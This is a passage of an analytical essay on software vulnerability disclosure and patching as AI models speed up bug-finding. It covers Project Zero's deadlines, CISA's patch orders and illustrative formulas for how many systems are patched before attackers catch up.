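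The third reason is Project Zero's growing workload. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Under the old policy, it often exchanged several messages with a vendor just to agree on whether a flaw was fixed. With a set date, they don't need to agree on this, and both sides can automate the process.

The team sets the same deadline for every flaw regardless of severity, except that vendors get only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Silvanovich argues that severity changes how much harm an attack does, but not how likely attackers are to find the flaw. The team can also delay publication to prevent widespread harm, but has done so only five times in 12 years. The longest delay, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in processor chips.

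A single deadline is hardest to meet when a fix has to pass through several companies. CyberScoop reported that Tim Willis, the head of Project Zero, calls the delay before the first company's fix reaches other companies' products the "upstream patch gap". Since July 2025, the team has announced the vendor, the product and the report date soon after it reports a vulnerability, partly so that those other companies can prepare. Under a 30-day limit, if a chip maker needed 20 days for its fix, the module maker and the device brand would have to share the remaining ten.

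### How vendors met the 90-day limit

Before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Project Zero (2019, updated July 2025) reports much better results with a 90-day deadline. Of 1,927 flaws since February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day extension. The team published the other 60 without a patch. One vendor became 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

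Vendors may also have had other reasons to speed up in those years, and Project Zero has no comparison group without a deadline. But the drop from more than six months to less than three is large, and the deadline is a plausible cause.

The new policy has no extension. If vendors had worked at the same pace without one, Project Zero would have published 298 of the 1,927 flaws (15%) before a patch was available, five times as many as it did. The real number would have been lower, because some vendors probably used the extra two weeks only because they were available. These totals don't show how many vendors had finished by day 60 or day 30, so they do little to predict how many will miss the next two deadlines.

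Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly helps attackers, because turning a report into a working attack took a lot of effort and anyone who could do it could also find their own flaws. Language models weaken that argument by reducing the effort. The case for publishing on time now depends more on how often attackers already know about the flaw, and Project Zero says it cannot be sure whether they know about any given one.

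Vendors raised a similar concern when Project Zero consulted them about the new policy. They mainly objected that cutting the deadline immediately would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also feared having to fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others. Project Zero acknowledged years ago that some vendors already put its reports first. Vendors that had no chance of meeting a deadline might also stop trying.

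Silvanovich accepts that secrecy still has some short-term benefit, so the limit falls in steps over about 14 months. The team hopes vendors will use that time to speed up all their fixes.

Deadlines probably work better on companies with paid staff than on volunteers. By 20 August 2026, a strict 90-day rule would have made public every flaw that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by 22 May. Most of them still had no known fix in November, so publication would probably have given attackers hundreds of real flaws that nobody had had time to repair.

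### Federal agencies and the KEV catalogue

Vendors have deadlines for releasing patches, and CISA sets deadlines for government agencies to install them. In November 2021, CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a binding order to federal civilian agencies, created the KEV catalogue and required agencies to fix every flaw in it by a set date. ITPro's *CISA gives civilian agencies two weeks to patch recent security exploits* reports that agencies had two weeks to fix flaws from 2021 and until May 2022 to fix older ones.

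Later deadlines were usually two or three weeks, though accounts differ. CISA reports 15 days for flaws reachable from the internet and 25 days for the rest, while The Record reports three weeks for nearly all flaws. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that CISA did not penalise those that missed a deadline.

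When the catalogue reached 1,000 flaws in 2023, CISA reported that the share of KEV flaws left open for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at federal agencies. It had fallen by 31% at state and local governments and at infrastructure operators that use CISA's scanning service. The order did not bind these state, local and infrastructure organisations, but they could read the same catalogue.

If the share had started at 50% in both groups, it would have fallen to 14% at the agencies and about 35% elsewhere, leaving the agencies with about 60% fewer old flaws than the other group. If the two groups were otherwise alike, that difference is the effect of the order.

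The comparison is imperfect because agencies have larger budgets than most towns, and some of their progress may have come from clearing the older flaws that were due in May 2022. CISA was also judging its own programme. Even so, the gap is large, and it appeared without any fines. It also concerns the slowest cases, which may matter most.

The evidence from organisations outside the government is harder to interpret. Bitsight (2024) found that half of KEV flaws disappeared from its scans within 175 days in 2023, compared with 621 days for other flaws. This comparison overstates the catalogue's effect, because flaws in the catalogue tend to be more serious. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* reports that when Bitsight compared flaws of similar severity, owners fixed critical KEV flaws 2.6 times faster than other critical flaws, but there was almost no difference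 for medium-severity flaws.

Even 175 days is many times longer than the deadlines. On average, organisations met 40% of the deadlines, though some met all of them and others met none. A published list of urgent flaws seems to help a little by itself, and more when somebody has to report on it.

### From two weeks to three days

On 1 May 2026, Reuters' *US officials weigh cutting deadlines to fix digital flaws* reported that officials wanted to cut the usual deadline for fixing KEV flaws from two weeks to three days because they worried that attackers would use models such as Claude Mythos Preview. Kecia Hoyt of the security firm Flashpoint objected that companies have to test patches in detail and that three days is "simply impossible for some environments". Nitin Natarajan, a former deputy director of CISA, supported the idea but doubted that the agency could manage it after deep job cuts.

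CISA adopted a narrower version. Its order of 10 June, BOD 26-04, applies the three-day limit only to the most dangerous flaws and lets agencies postpone work on many others. The deadline depends on four questions:

- Can attackers reach the machine from the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Does the attack give them full or only partial control?

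The table shows the deadlines for KEV flaws on internet-facing machines. It draws on The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* and 陳's *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (2026).

| Attackers can automate the attack | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Full | 3 days |
| Yes | Partial | 3 days |
| No | Full | 3 days |
| No | Partial | 14 days |

The three-day deadline includes weekends. Agencies must fix less urgent flaws within 14 days, within 60 days or by the next system upgrade. If a flaw gives attackers full control, the agency must also check whether they have already broken in, because patching does not remove attackers who are already inside.

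At one large agency that CISA studied, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day limit and about 60% could wait for the next upgrade. At that rate, an agency with 100,000 open flaws would still have 1,000 to fix within three days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He said on LinkedIn that he doubted more than a hundred agencies could keep to them, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

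Agencies also have to sort the flaws first. Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, notes that CISA has rated only 45.8% of CVE numbers, so agencies have to judge the rest themselves. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells such ratings. The missing ratings probably matter less for the three-day group, since CISA has to examine a flaw before adding it to the catalogue.

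Agencies, like companies, are slow to patch partly because they don't know what they own. To address this, CISA (2026) also requires agencies to label every machine that is open to the internet and to confirm the list of their internet addresses each quarter.

Agencies have 180 days to adopt the new deadlines, until 7 December 2026, so there are no results yet. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has set the same date for matching rules, so the change also applies to some private companies. CISA encourages other companies to follow the order but cannot require it.

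CISA had already set deadlines this short in February 2026, when it gave agencies four days to fix one flaw in SolarWinds software and three days to fix another. The day after the new order came out, it gave them three days to patch a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a gateway for mobile devices, as SC Media's *CISA gives agencies 3 days to patch maximum severity Ivanti vulnerability* reports. Ivanti had published its advisory two days earlier, so the deadline fell five days after the advisory.

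How long agencies had to fix the PHP flaws depends heavily on the starting date. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a deadline of 29 October, which was eight days after the fixes and 12 days after the first known attempt to exploit the flaws.

A three-day limit that starts when CISA confirms attacks cannot protect the first victims. It would also do little for flaws that defenders find during an exclusive window. According to The Record, the limit covers only flaws that attackers are already using, so a newly fixed flaw without known attacks would get a longer deadline. An agency could follow the rules and still leave that flaw unpatched until the first attacks, then have three days to patch it.

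### Protection without a patch

A three-day deadline is more realistic if an agency does not have to install a patch. 陳 reports that agencies may instead disable the affected system or take it off the internet. Most French supermarkets that disconnected their freezer controllers did so in under three days.

Vendors can sometimes protect users in a similar way. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) lists the stages that make an ordinary patch slow. These include testing, installation and approval by another company, such as the mobile network operators that must approve some phone updates.

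Large vendors have emergency systems that deal with a small number of flaws much faster than this. Silvanovich wrote the guide because some vendors worry that their normal updates could not stop an attack in time, and it urges them to plan for one in advance. Silvanovich's November policy mentions one method, temporarily disabling the vulnerable part of a program.

A remote switch is one way to do this. Suppose the invented file-transfer program downloads a small settings file from its vendor every hour, and one setting turns off incoming transfers from strangers. If the vendor changes that setting, every connected copy is protected within about an hour, with no installation or restart. In the original example, the patch took 30 days to reach half of the machines. The drawback is that customers can't receive files from strangers until they install the patch.

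The vendor has to build the switch in advance and can't use it on machines without an internet connection, such as many factory controllers. Switching off part of a program also shows attackers where to look, although they can't use what they find on machines where that part is off. A vendor can do this for only a few flaws at a time. Microsoft fixed 1,413 flaws in October 2026 and could hardly have switched off that many functions.

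Permanently removing a function is slower but avoids the need to repair it. In October 2025, Microsoft deleted a driver for old Agere modems from Windows instead of patching a flaw in it that attackers were already exploiting. Action1's *Patch Tuesday October 2025* (2025) reports that most Windows computers had the driver and that an attack worked even without a modem. The update stopped the modems from working, and users still had to install it, so Microsoft avoided a repair but did not shorten the patch gap.

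Under its new policy, Project Zero no longer has to decide whether a measure such as switching off the vulnerable function counts as a fix. A vendor that has done this by the deadline has protected its users, even if the patch is months away.

### When a fast update fails

An update that reaches every machine quickly can break them all if it is faulty. CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start normally, and staff had to repair them by hand.

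The update was a small file specifying which new attacks CrowdStrike's software should look for, not a security patch. The company sent such files to all its customers at once. A remote switch works in much the same way, so it needs the same care.

The usual safeguard is to update a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. An hour's delay adds little risk of attack even when attackers need only nine hours to build an exploit, as in the case Axios described, but a week of testing adds much more.

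Hasty patches can also fail to fix the flaw, as PaperCut's first emergency patch did. Project Zero has seen several first patches that were incomplete or added a new flaw.

Whether an owner should skip the tests depends on the flaw. Suppose an untested patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs €10,000, and a week of testing would prevent it. Skipping the tests then costs €100 on average. If a break-in would cost €1 million, skipping them is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in during that week is above 0.01%.

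If attackers are already using a flaw, an owner's chance of being attacked through it might be 1%, a hundred times the level needed to justify patching without testing. In Google's data, only 0.23% of flaws are ever attacked, so the same owner's chance for a randomly chosen flaw would be about 0.002%, and testing first is the better choice. This supports CISA's decision to set a three-day limit for a few flaws instead of a shorter limit for all of them.

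When defenders find a flaw before attackers do, the vendor can test a patch for weeks before releasing it, and the delay adds little risk for users as long as the flaw stays secret. After the release, owners who want to test the patch themselves no longer have the protection of secrecy.

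## What three, six or twelve months could fix

During an exclusive window, defenders have to find a flaw, the vendor has to fix it and owners have to install the fix. Each day spent finding and fixing the flaw leaves one day less for installation. A short formula, meant as an illustration and not a published result, gives a rough estimate of what owners could achieve in the time left.

### The share patched when the window closes

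Suppose the window lasts W days, defenders find a flaw on day d and the vendor releases the patch v days later. A share u of the affected systems never gets the patch, and the rest get it with a constant half-life of h days. When the window closes, the share of patched systems is

(1 − u) × (1 − 2^(−(W − d − v)/h))

or zero if no days remain after the release.

If defenders have a window of 180 days, find a flaw on day 60 and get a fix from the vendor 60 days later, owners have 60 days left to patch. Assuming that all of them patch eventually and that the number of unpatched systems halves every 43 days, which is Verizon's median, 62% of systems are patched before the window closes. With Moody's figure of 87 days, only 38% are.

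The table applies the formula to four kinds of system. The first percentage in each cell is for a flaw defenders find on day 30. The percentage in brackets is the average for flaws they find at a steady pace throughout the window.

| System | v | h | u | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-updating software | 15 | 14 | 5% | 85% (58%) | 95% (76%) | 95% (86%) |
| Company servers | 60 | 74 | 10% | 0% (4%) | 51% (24%) | 83% (50%) |
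| Industrial systems | 120 | 180 | 50% | 0% (0%) | 5% (2%) | 28% (12%) |
| Unsupported devices | no fix | – | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The inputs are rough choices based on the patching data in earlier sections. I set the half-life for servers at 74 days because Moody's median includes machines that nobody has patched. If 10% of servers never get the patch and the others have a half-life of 74 days, half of all servers are patched after 87 days. The 120 days for industrial systems include 60 for the supplier's approval and the plant's planning.

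The figures in brackets are the better guide to a large programme, because defenders keep finding flaws until the head start ends, and owners have almost no time to install fixes for those found in the last weeks. For servers, even a full year protects only half of the systems on average.

Faster installation helps servers more than faster discovery does. In the 180-day case, 51% of servers have the patch in time. Finding the flaw on the first day instead of day 30 would raise this to 61%, and fixing it in a week instead of 60 days would raise it to 66%. Halving the installation half-life would raise it to 73%, but an AI model that finds flaws and writes patches does not by itself speed up installation.

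Many vendors take longer than 60 days to fix a reported flaw. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review led by the US standards agency NIST, sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. If a fix takes 100 days, the 51% falls to 34%.

The formula also applies only if the vendor fixes the flaw. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed 58% to 94% of the flaws in carefully selected reports, but only 5% to 26% of the flaws that finders reported in bulk. If maintainers fix a quarter of the flaws and owners patch 51% of servers for each fix, the programme closes about 13% of the openings it found. The bulk and selected reports are only loosely comparable, since they covered different software and flaws of different severity.

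The 14-day half-life may be too short for self-updating software. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which silent updates took 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines, and manual updates took 41. With a half-life of 27 days, the share patched in a three-month window drops from 85% to 65%.

### Why the one-year figures are too high

Real patching curves flatten because they combine machines with very different half-lives. Suppose half of a company's machines have a half-life of 14 days and the other half 200 days. The company would patch half of all its machines in 41 days, close to Verizon's median. After 180 days, 27% would still be unpatched, nearly all of them from the slow half, compared with 5% if every machine had a half-life of 41 days.

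The share u corrects for this only in part, because it treats every machine as either normal or unpatchable. The formula therefore makes long windows look better than they are. Lbath and colleagues also cite evidence that companies can need more than six months to patch 90% of their staff computers, even though these are supposed to be easy to patch.

### What faster attacks cost

Time-to-exploit matters for the days after a patch comes out. If systems have a constant half-life of h days, a share 2^(−t/h) is still open t days after the release. When attacks begin on day T, adding up that share from day T onwards gives the average number of days for which a system is open to attack:

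(h/ln 2) × 2^(−T/h)

| Half-life | Attacks begin after 63 days | After 5 days | After 0 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| 14 days | 0.9 | 16 | 20 |
| 43 days | 22 | 57 | 62 |
| 87 days | 76 | 121 | 126 |

The 63-day and 5-day columns use Mandiant's mean times-to-exploit for 2018–2019 and 2023. For an owner with a patching half-life of 43 days, the fall from 63 to 5 days added 35 days of exposure, and the further fall to zero added only 5. At −7 days, Mandiant's estimate for 2025, every system is also exposed for the week before the patch, which brings total exposure to 69 days. Most of the increase came before 2024, when AI models could not yet find many flaws in real software.

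This calculation probably exaggerates the change, because it uses a mean and ignores the spread. If attackers in 2018 had exploited half of the flaws on day 0 and half on day 126, the mean would also have been 63 days, but the average exposure would have been 35 days instead of 22. The rise from 35 to 57 days would still be larger than any later change.

*Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) reports an alarming forecast from the Zero Day Clock that the average time from disclosure to attack will fall from a day in 2026 to a minute in 2027. For an owner with a half-life of 43 days, this would add only one day to 61 days of exposure. Only owners who patch within days would notice much difference. At a half-life of 3 days, exposure triples when the time to attack falls from five days to zero.

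### Whether attackers would find the same flaws

Fixing a flaw during the window prevents attacks only if attackers would have found it later. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, turned this into a decision for someone who has just found a flaw. Releasing a patch leads to attacks on unpatched machines, with a cost C_pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing if nobody else finds the flaw. If attackers do find it, they first use it in secret, with a cost C_priv, and then the secret gets out and the public attacks follow anyway. With p as the chance that attackers find the flaw, releasing the patch reduces the expected damage if

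p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret and public attacks cost the same, p has to be above 50%.

The best-known measurement of p is much lower. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection covering 14 years. Outsiders had typically found and disclosed less than 1% of the flaws after 90 days and about 5.7% after one year. If p is 5.7%, secret attacks would have to do more than 16 times as much harm as public ones to justify releasing a patch.

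That figure may be too low. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, which at a constant rate would mean about 13% become public each year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the collection was small and perhaps unusual, and that the study measured how often flaws became public, not how often a hostile agency secretly found them. An exploit seller told Motherboard, in *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, that flaws last closer to one year on average.

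Rescorla's estimates relied on people finding flaws independently of one another. In a mailing-list exchange, a critic objected that experience strongly suggested the opposite. Rescorla (2004) conceded that the question was open and needed more study.

The critic looks closer to the truth now that people use AI to find bugs. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Tarreau says reports rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years, and that the team now gets duplicates daily, which "never happened before". The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* quotes an estimate that about 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates.

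The share of reports that are duplicates differs from the chance that a given flaw is rediscovered. If 30% of 100 reports are duplicates, the reports cover 70 different flaws. If each duplicate concerns a different flaw, two people have found 30 of those 70 flaws, or 43%. If a few obvious flaws account for most of the duplicates, the share is far lower. In a smaller sample, OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* lists 14 flaws with CVE numbers, two of which somebody else had also reported.

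Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, blames duplicate bug reports on people using the same tools. Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026) describes the kernel's current guidance, under which finders should treat most AI-found flaws as public from the start. A period of exclusive access to a stronger model delays duplicate discovery only for flaws that weaker, public models cannot find.

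Tests suggest that small, cheap AI models can find many flaws. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues at the security firm AISLE gave ten such models the code containing 95 flaws that AISLE's own AI system had already found. In four attempts, the best model found 65. All ten together found 84 when they also had a generated briefing on the code. Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in programs written in C, the language of much basic internet software. However, the models only had to examine files they were given, which is much easier than searching a whole project.

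AI models also seem to find many of the same bugs as each other. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 open-source projects had fixed over 18 months, then had AI agents search the older code. The agents found at most 21% of these bugs, but about 85% of what they reported was real. The findings from separate runs of one model overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes, even within the same type of bug. The bugs were not limited to security flaws, but the result suggests that AI search is better than human bug-hunting for removing the bugs that attackers' AI models would find.

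The flaws that attackers and defenders find still overlap only partly. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared five identical scans of the same code by each of several AI models. When a model found a flaw that a conventional scanner also reports, it did so in all five runs 85% of the time. Of the models' other reports, only 14% appeared in every run, and half appeared just once. Some of those were probably false alarms. If the rest were real, attackers who repeat a search will find flaws that defenders missed by chance.

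### Whether the flaws run out

Even a high chance of rediscovery does not protect a program that has thousands of flaws left. Suppose defenders fix 90% of the flaws in a program and an attacker later finds ten of the original flaws at random. The chance that at least one of the ten is still open is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The chance is lower if the attacker's tools tend to find the same flaws as the defenders' tools.

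Rescorla looked for signs that flaws were running out in four operating systems from the 1990s and 2000, including Windows NT 4.0. The rate of discovery did not clearly fall in any of them. If flaws never become scarcer, fixing a few hundred makes no noticeable difference to an attacker.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter reached a more hopeful result. They argued that Rescorla's database often gave the wrong age for a flaw, and traced flaws through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. Of the flaws already present in the 1998 version, people reported 58 in the first half of the 7.5-year study and 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that about two-thirds of the old flaws had been found. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the data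 to 22 years and also found that OpenBSD became more secure.

The decline was slow, however. Half of the old flaws reported had survived for at least 2.6 years, far longer than any expected exclusive window. Ozment and Schechter also had no data on how hard people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline could reflect a loss of interest.

A new search method can find flaws that earlier searches missed. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's kernel that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. It entered the code around 2003, in the middle of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. In the Linux kernel, which has more than 30 million lines of code, OpenAI's models found hundreds of issues and produced 24 working exploits that give an ordinary user the same control.

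So far, public records do not show that undiscovered old flaws are running out. Lbath and colleagues found that reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent in July to October 2026 as in 2025. The researchers know the age of the code for most Linux kernel flaws but for only 2% to 3% of the others. The surge could also be the start of a successful clear-out, since every old flaw has to appear in the records before it is gone.

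The best evidence that flaws can become scarce comes from browsers. OpenAI reports that Mozilla fixed a flaw in Firefox two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers demonstrate new attacks for prizes. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, and nobody demonstrated a successful attack on it. OpenAI attributes the withdrawals to the fix, though the teams may have had other reasons. If all five were relying on that one flaw, easily exploitable flaws in Firefox were already rare.

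### When an early patch does harm

A patch released during the window reveals its flaw to attackers who do not yet have the strong model. Rescorla's condition shows when releasing the patch is still worthwhile, if exposure stands in for cost. Suppose attackers begin exploiting a patched flaw immediately, and a zero-day stays secret for 30 days before the vendor releases a fix. Rescorla cites a rough estimate of a month for this secret period.

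| Half-life | Exposure after a patch | Chance of rediscovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4 days | 13% |
| 14 days | 20 days | 40% |
| 43 days | 62 days | 67% |
| 87 days | 126 days | 81% |

An early patch is worthwhile for a browser whose users restart within days, even if attackers would probably never have found the flaw, but for servers that are patched slowly it is worthwhile only if attackers were likely to find the flaw. Slow installation therefore limits the benefit of a head start and raises the risk that an early patch does more harm than good.

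These thresholds assume that attackers use every patch, which is far from true. If they use only one in a hundred, the thresholds fall by a factor of 100. At a half-life of 43 days, a 0.7% chance of attackers independently finding and using the flaw would then justify the release. The table is therefore a fair guide only to the few flaws that attackers find attractive. It also treats a day of secret attacks as equal to a day of public ones, although fewer attackers take part while a flaw is secret.

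Attackers may start developing attacks from more patches. Torvalds recalled that Linux developers used to fix flaws quietly and that usually nobody worked out what had happened. In spring 2026, a public analysis of one fix appeared within three hours, according to The Register's *Dirty Frag, Copy Fail, Fragnesia*. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out.

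Their records of real attacks are less alarming. For flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days, the median time from publication to listing has stayed between two and five days in every year since 2022. The median time for public exploit code to appear rose to five days in 2026, from one or two in earlier years. Listing dates are a poor substitute for attack dates, and these figures leave out attacks that were never made public. But they show no sign that the surge in patches for AI-found flaws has already made attackers faster.

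Vendors could avoid giving attackers early warning by holding patches back and releasing them together near the end of the window. But owners would lose months in which they could have installed the patches, which would defeat the purpose of the head start for systems that are slow to patch. Any leak before the release would also expose every owner.

### Protection that does not depend on each patch

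Some measures protect against flaws that nobody has found, so defenders do not have to patch each flaw before attackers exploit it. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 of these measures by the quality of the evidence.

Memory-safe programming languages, such as Rust, had the best results. They prevent a program from reading or writing memory it should not access, which rules out a class of flaws. On Android, this class fell from 76% of flaws in 2019 to below 20% in 2025 as Google wrote more new code in such languages, but that took six years. AI models can translate existing C code into Rust, but Lbath and colleagues found published successes only for programs of a few thousand lines at most.

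Removing code is quicker. In one line of work, researchers stripped the Linux kernel down to the parts a particular system needed, which removed 50% to 85% of the code that attackers could try to exploit. One vendor used a language model to cut a fifth of the code that outsiders can reach before they log in to OpenSSH, a remote-login program. A vendor could plausibly make cuts like these within several months.

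Defenders can also limit the damage. Chrome's Site Isolation puts each website in its own compartment, so that a malicious page cannot easily read data from another site. Reports of flaws that break this separation fell from nine to two in six months. Lbath and colleagues found only expert advice, not measured results, to support disconnecting old devices and restricting what each account can do. No study has tested any of the 15 measures against attackers who use AI.

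Owners still have to install a safer program, and an old controller that cannot be patched cannot receive a rewritten version either. But one installation fixes many flaws, including undiscovered ones. If an update removes a function with 20 undiscovered flaws, the system's owner needs one night of maintenance instead of having to install 20 patches over several years.

Disconnecting a device requires no new software. Between 12 and 14 October 2026, the number of visible Danfoss panels in France fell with a half-life of just over a day. According to the formula, that rate would protect nearly every device even in a three-month window. But those owners had just watched attackers ruin their neighbours' food, and nobody has shown that a quiet warning makes owners act nearly as fast.

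Mitigation also takes longer than the technical step itself. Dick O'Brien of the security firm Symantec told a conference in November that organisations should measure time to mitigate instead of time to patch. Coker reports O'Brien's example of an attack by AI agents on a Dutch institute in September. The institute detected the attack after 19 minutes but took another 19 hours to begin responding and nine more hours to contain it.

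### The case that a few months are enough

Mozilla makes this case most confidently. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Bobby Holley, Firefox's technology chief, called the defects "finite" and said defenders could finally find them all.

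Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers had an advantage because they could spend months of expensive human work on finding one flaw, while defenders had to find all of them. If an AI model can find every kind of flaw that a skilled person can, finding flaws becomes cheap for both sides, and defenders can afford to search all their code. Defenders also have the code first. OpenAI found five exploitable flaws in the part of Chrome that runs website programs, and Google fixed three of them within days of their introduction. A vendor that checks all new code this way needs the period of exclusive access only to find and fix the flaws already in its older code.

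This is persuasive for browsers, because the formula gives self-updating software a high share even in three months. By November, the number of flaws Mozilla fixed per release had fallen to almost 100, which may be an early sign that the stock of old flaws is shrinking. Mozilla may also have been searching less, and a stronger model could find a few hundred more.

The argument does not apply well to routers and other equipment that owners update by hand. Easier discovery also helps people find flaws in abandoned products, and only attackers have any use for those flaws.

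### The case that they are not

The data suggest that most of the delay in fixing flaws occurs where AI models have the least influence. The number of published flaws more than doubled in 2026, but vendors took about as long as before to fix each one. Restricting the strongest models gave defenders months, but they need years to secure old servers and controllers. Attackers also don't need to wait for the head start to end, because every patch reveals a flaw they can target.

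A supporter of a head start can reply that patching half of the servers still helps a lot. A worm that picks addresses at random spreads more slowly when fewer machines are vulnerable, which gives people time to react. Many companies also depend on a few large cloud providers, which can repair their own services without waiting for customers to act. If those providers and the makers of the main browsers finish patching in time, a small share of vendors will have protected a large share of users.

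This reply works for attacks that spread evenly. It is weaker where one unpatched machine lets an attacker into a whole network, as happened in hospitals and schools. If only 51% of servers have the patch, a company with many servers will probably still have some unpatched ones.

### Whether past data are a fair gauge

The patching data come from years when nobody had warned owners that attackers would soon have a much better tool. If a government gave owners a deadline, a list of flaws and money for staff, they might patch faster than any curve from 2025 shows. CISA's deadlines and the rush to disconnect French freezers show that owners can move faster when they have a strong reason.

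The usual figures may also be too optimistic, because most of them cover flaws in the KEV catalogue, while a window would mainly produce patches for flaws without known attacks. Using Moody's median of 107 days for flaws outside the catalogue lowers the share of servers patched in a six-month window from 51% to 44%.

Time-to-exploit figures are a worse gauge than patching figures because they reflect the tools attackers had at the time. Patching speed also has a much larger effect on the result and has changed little in years. However, Lbath and colleagues point out that steady records could mean either that defenders have handled far more flaws without slowing down or that attackers are not yet using AI enough for it to show in the records. If the second explanation is right, past attack data are a poor guide to the months after a window closes.
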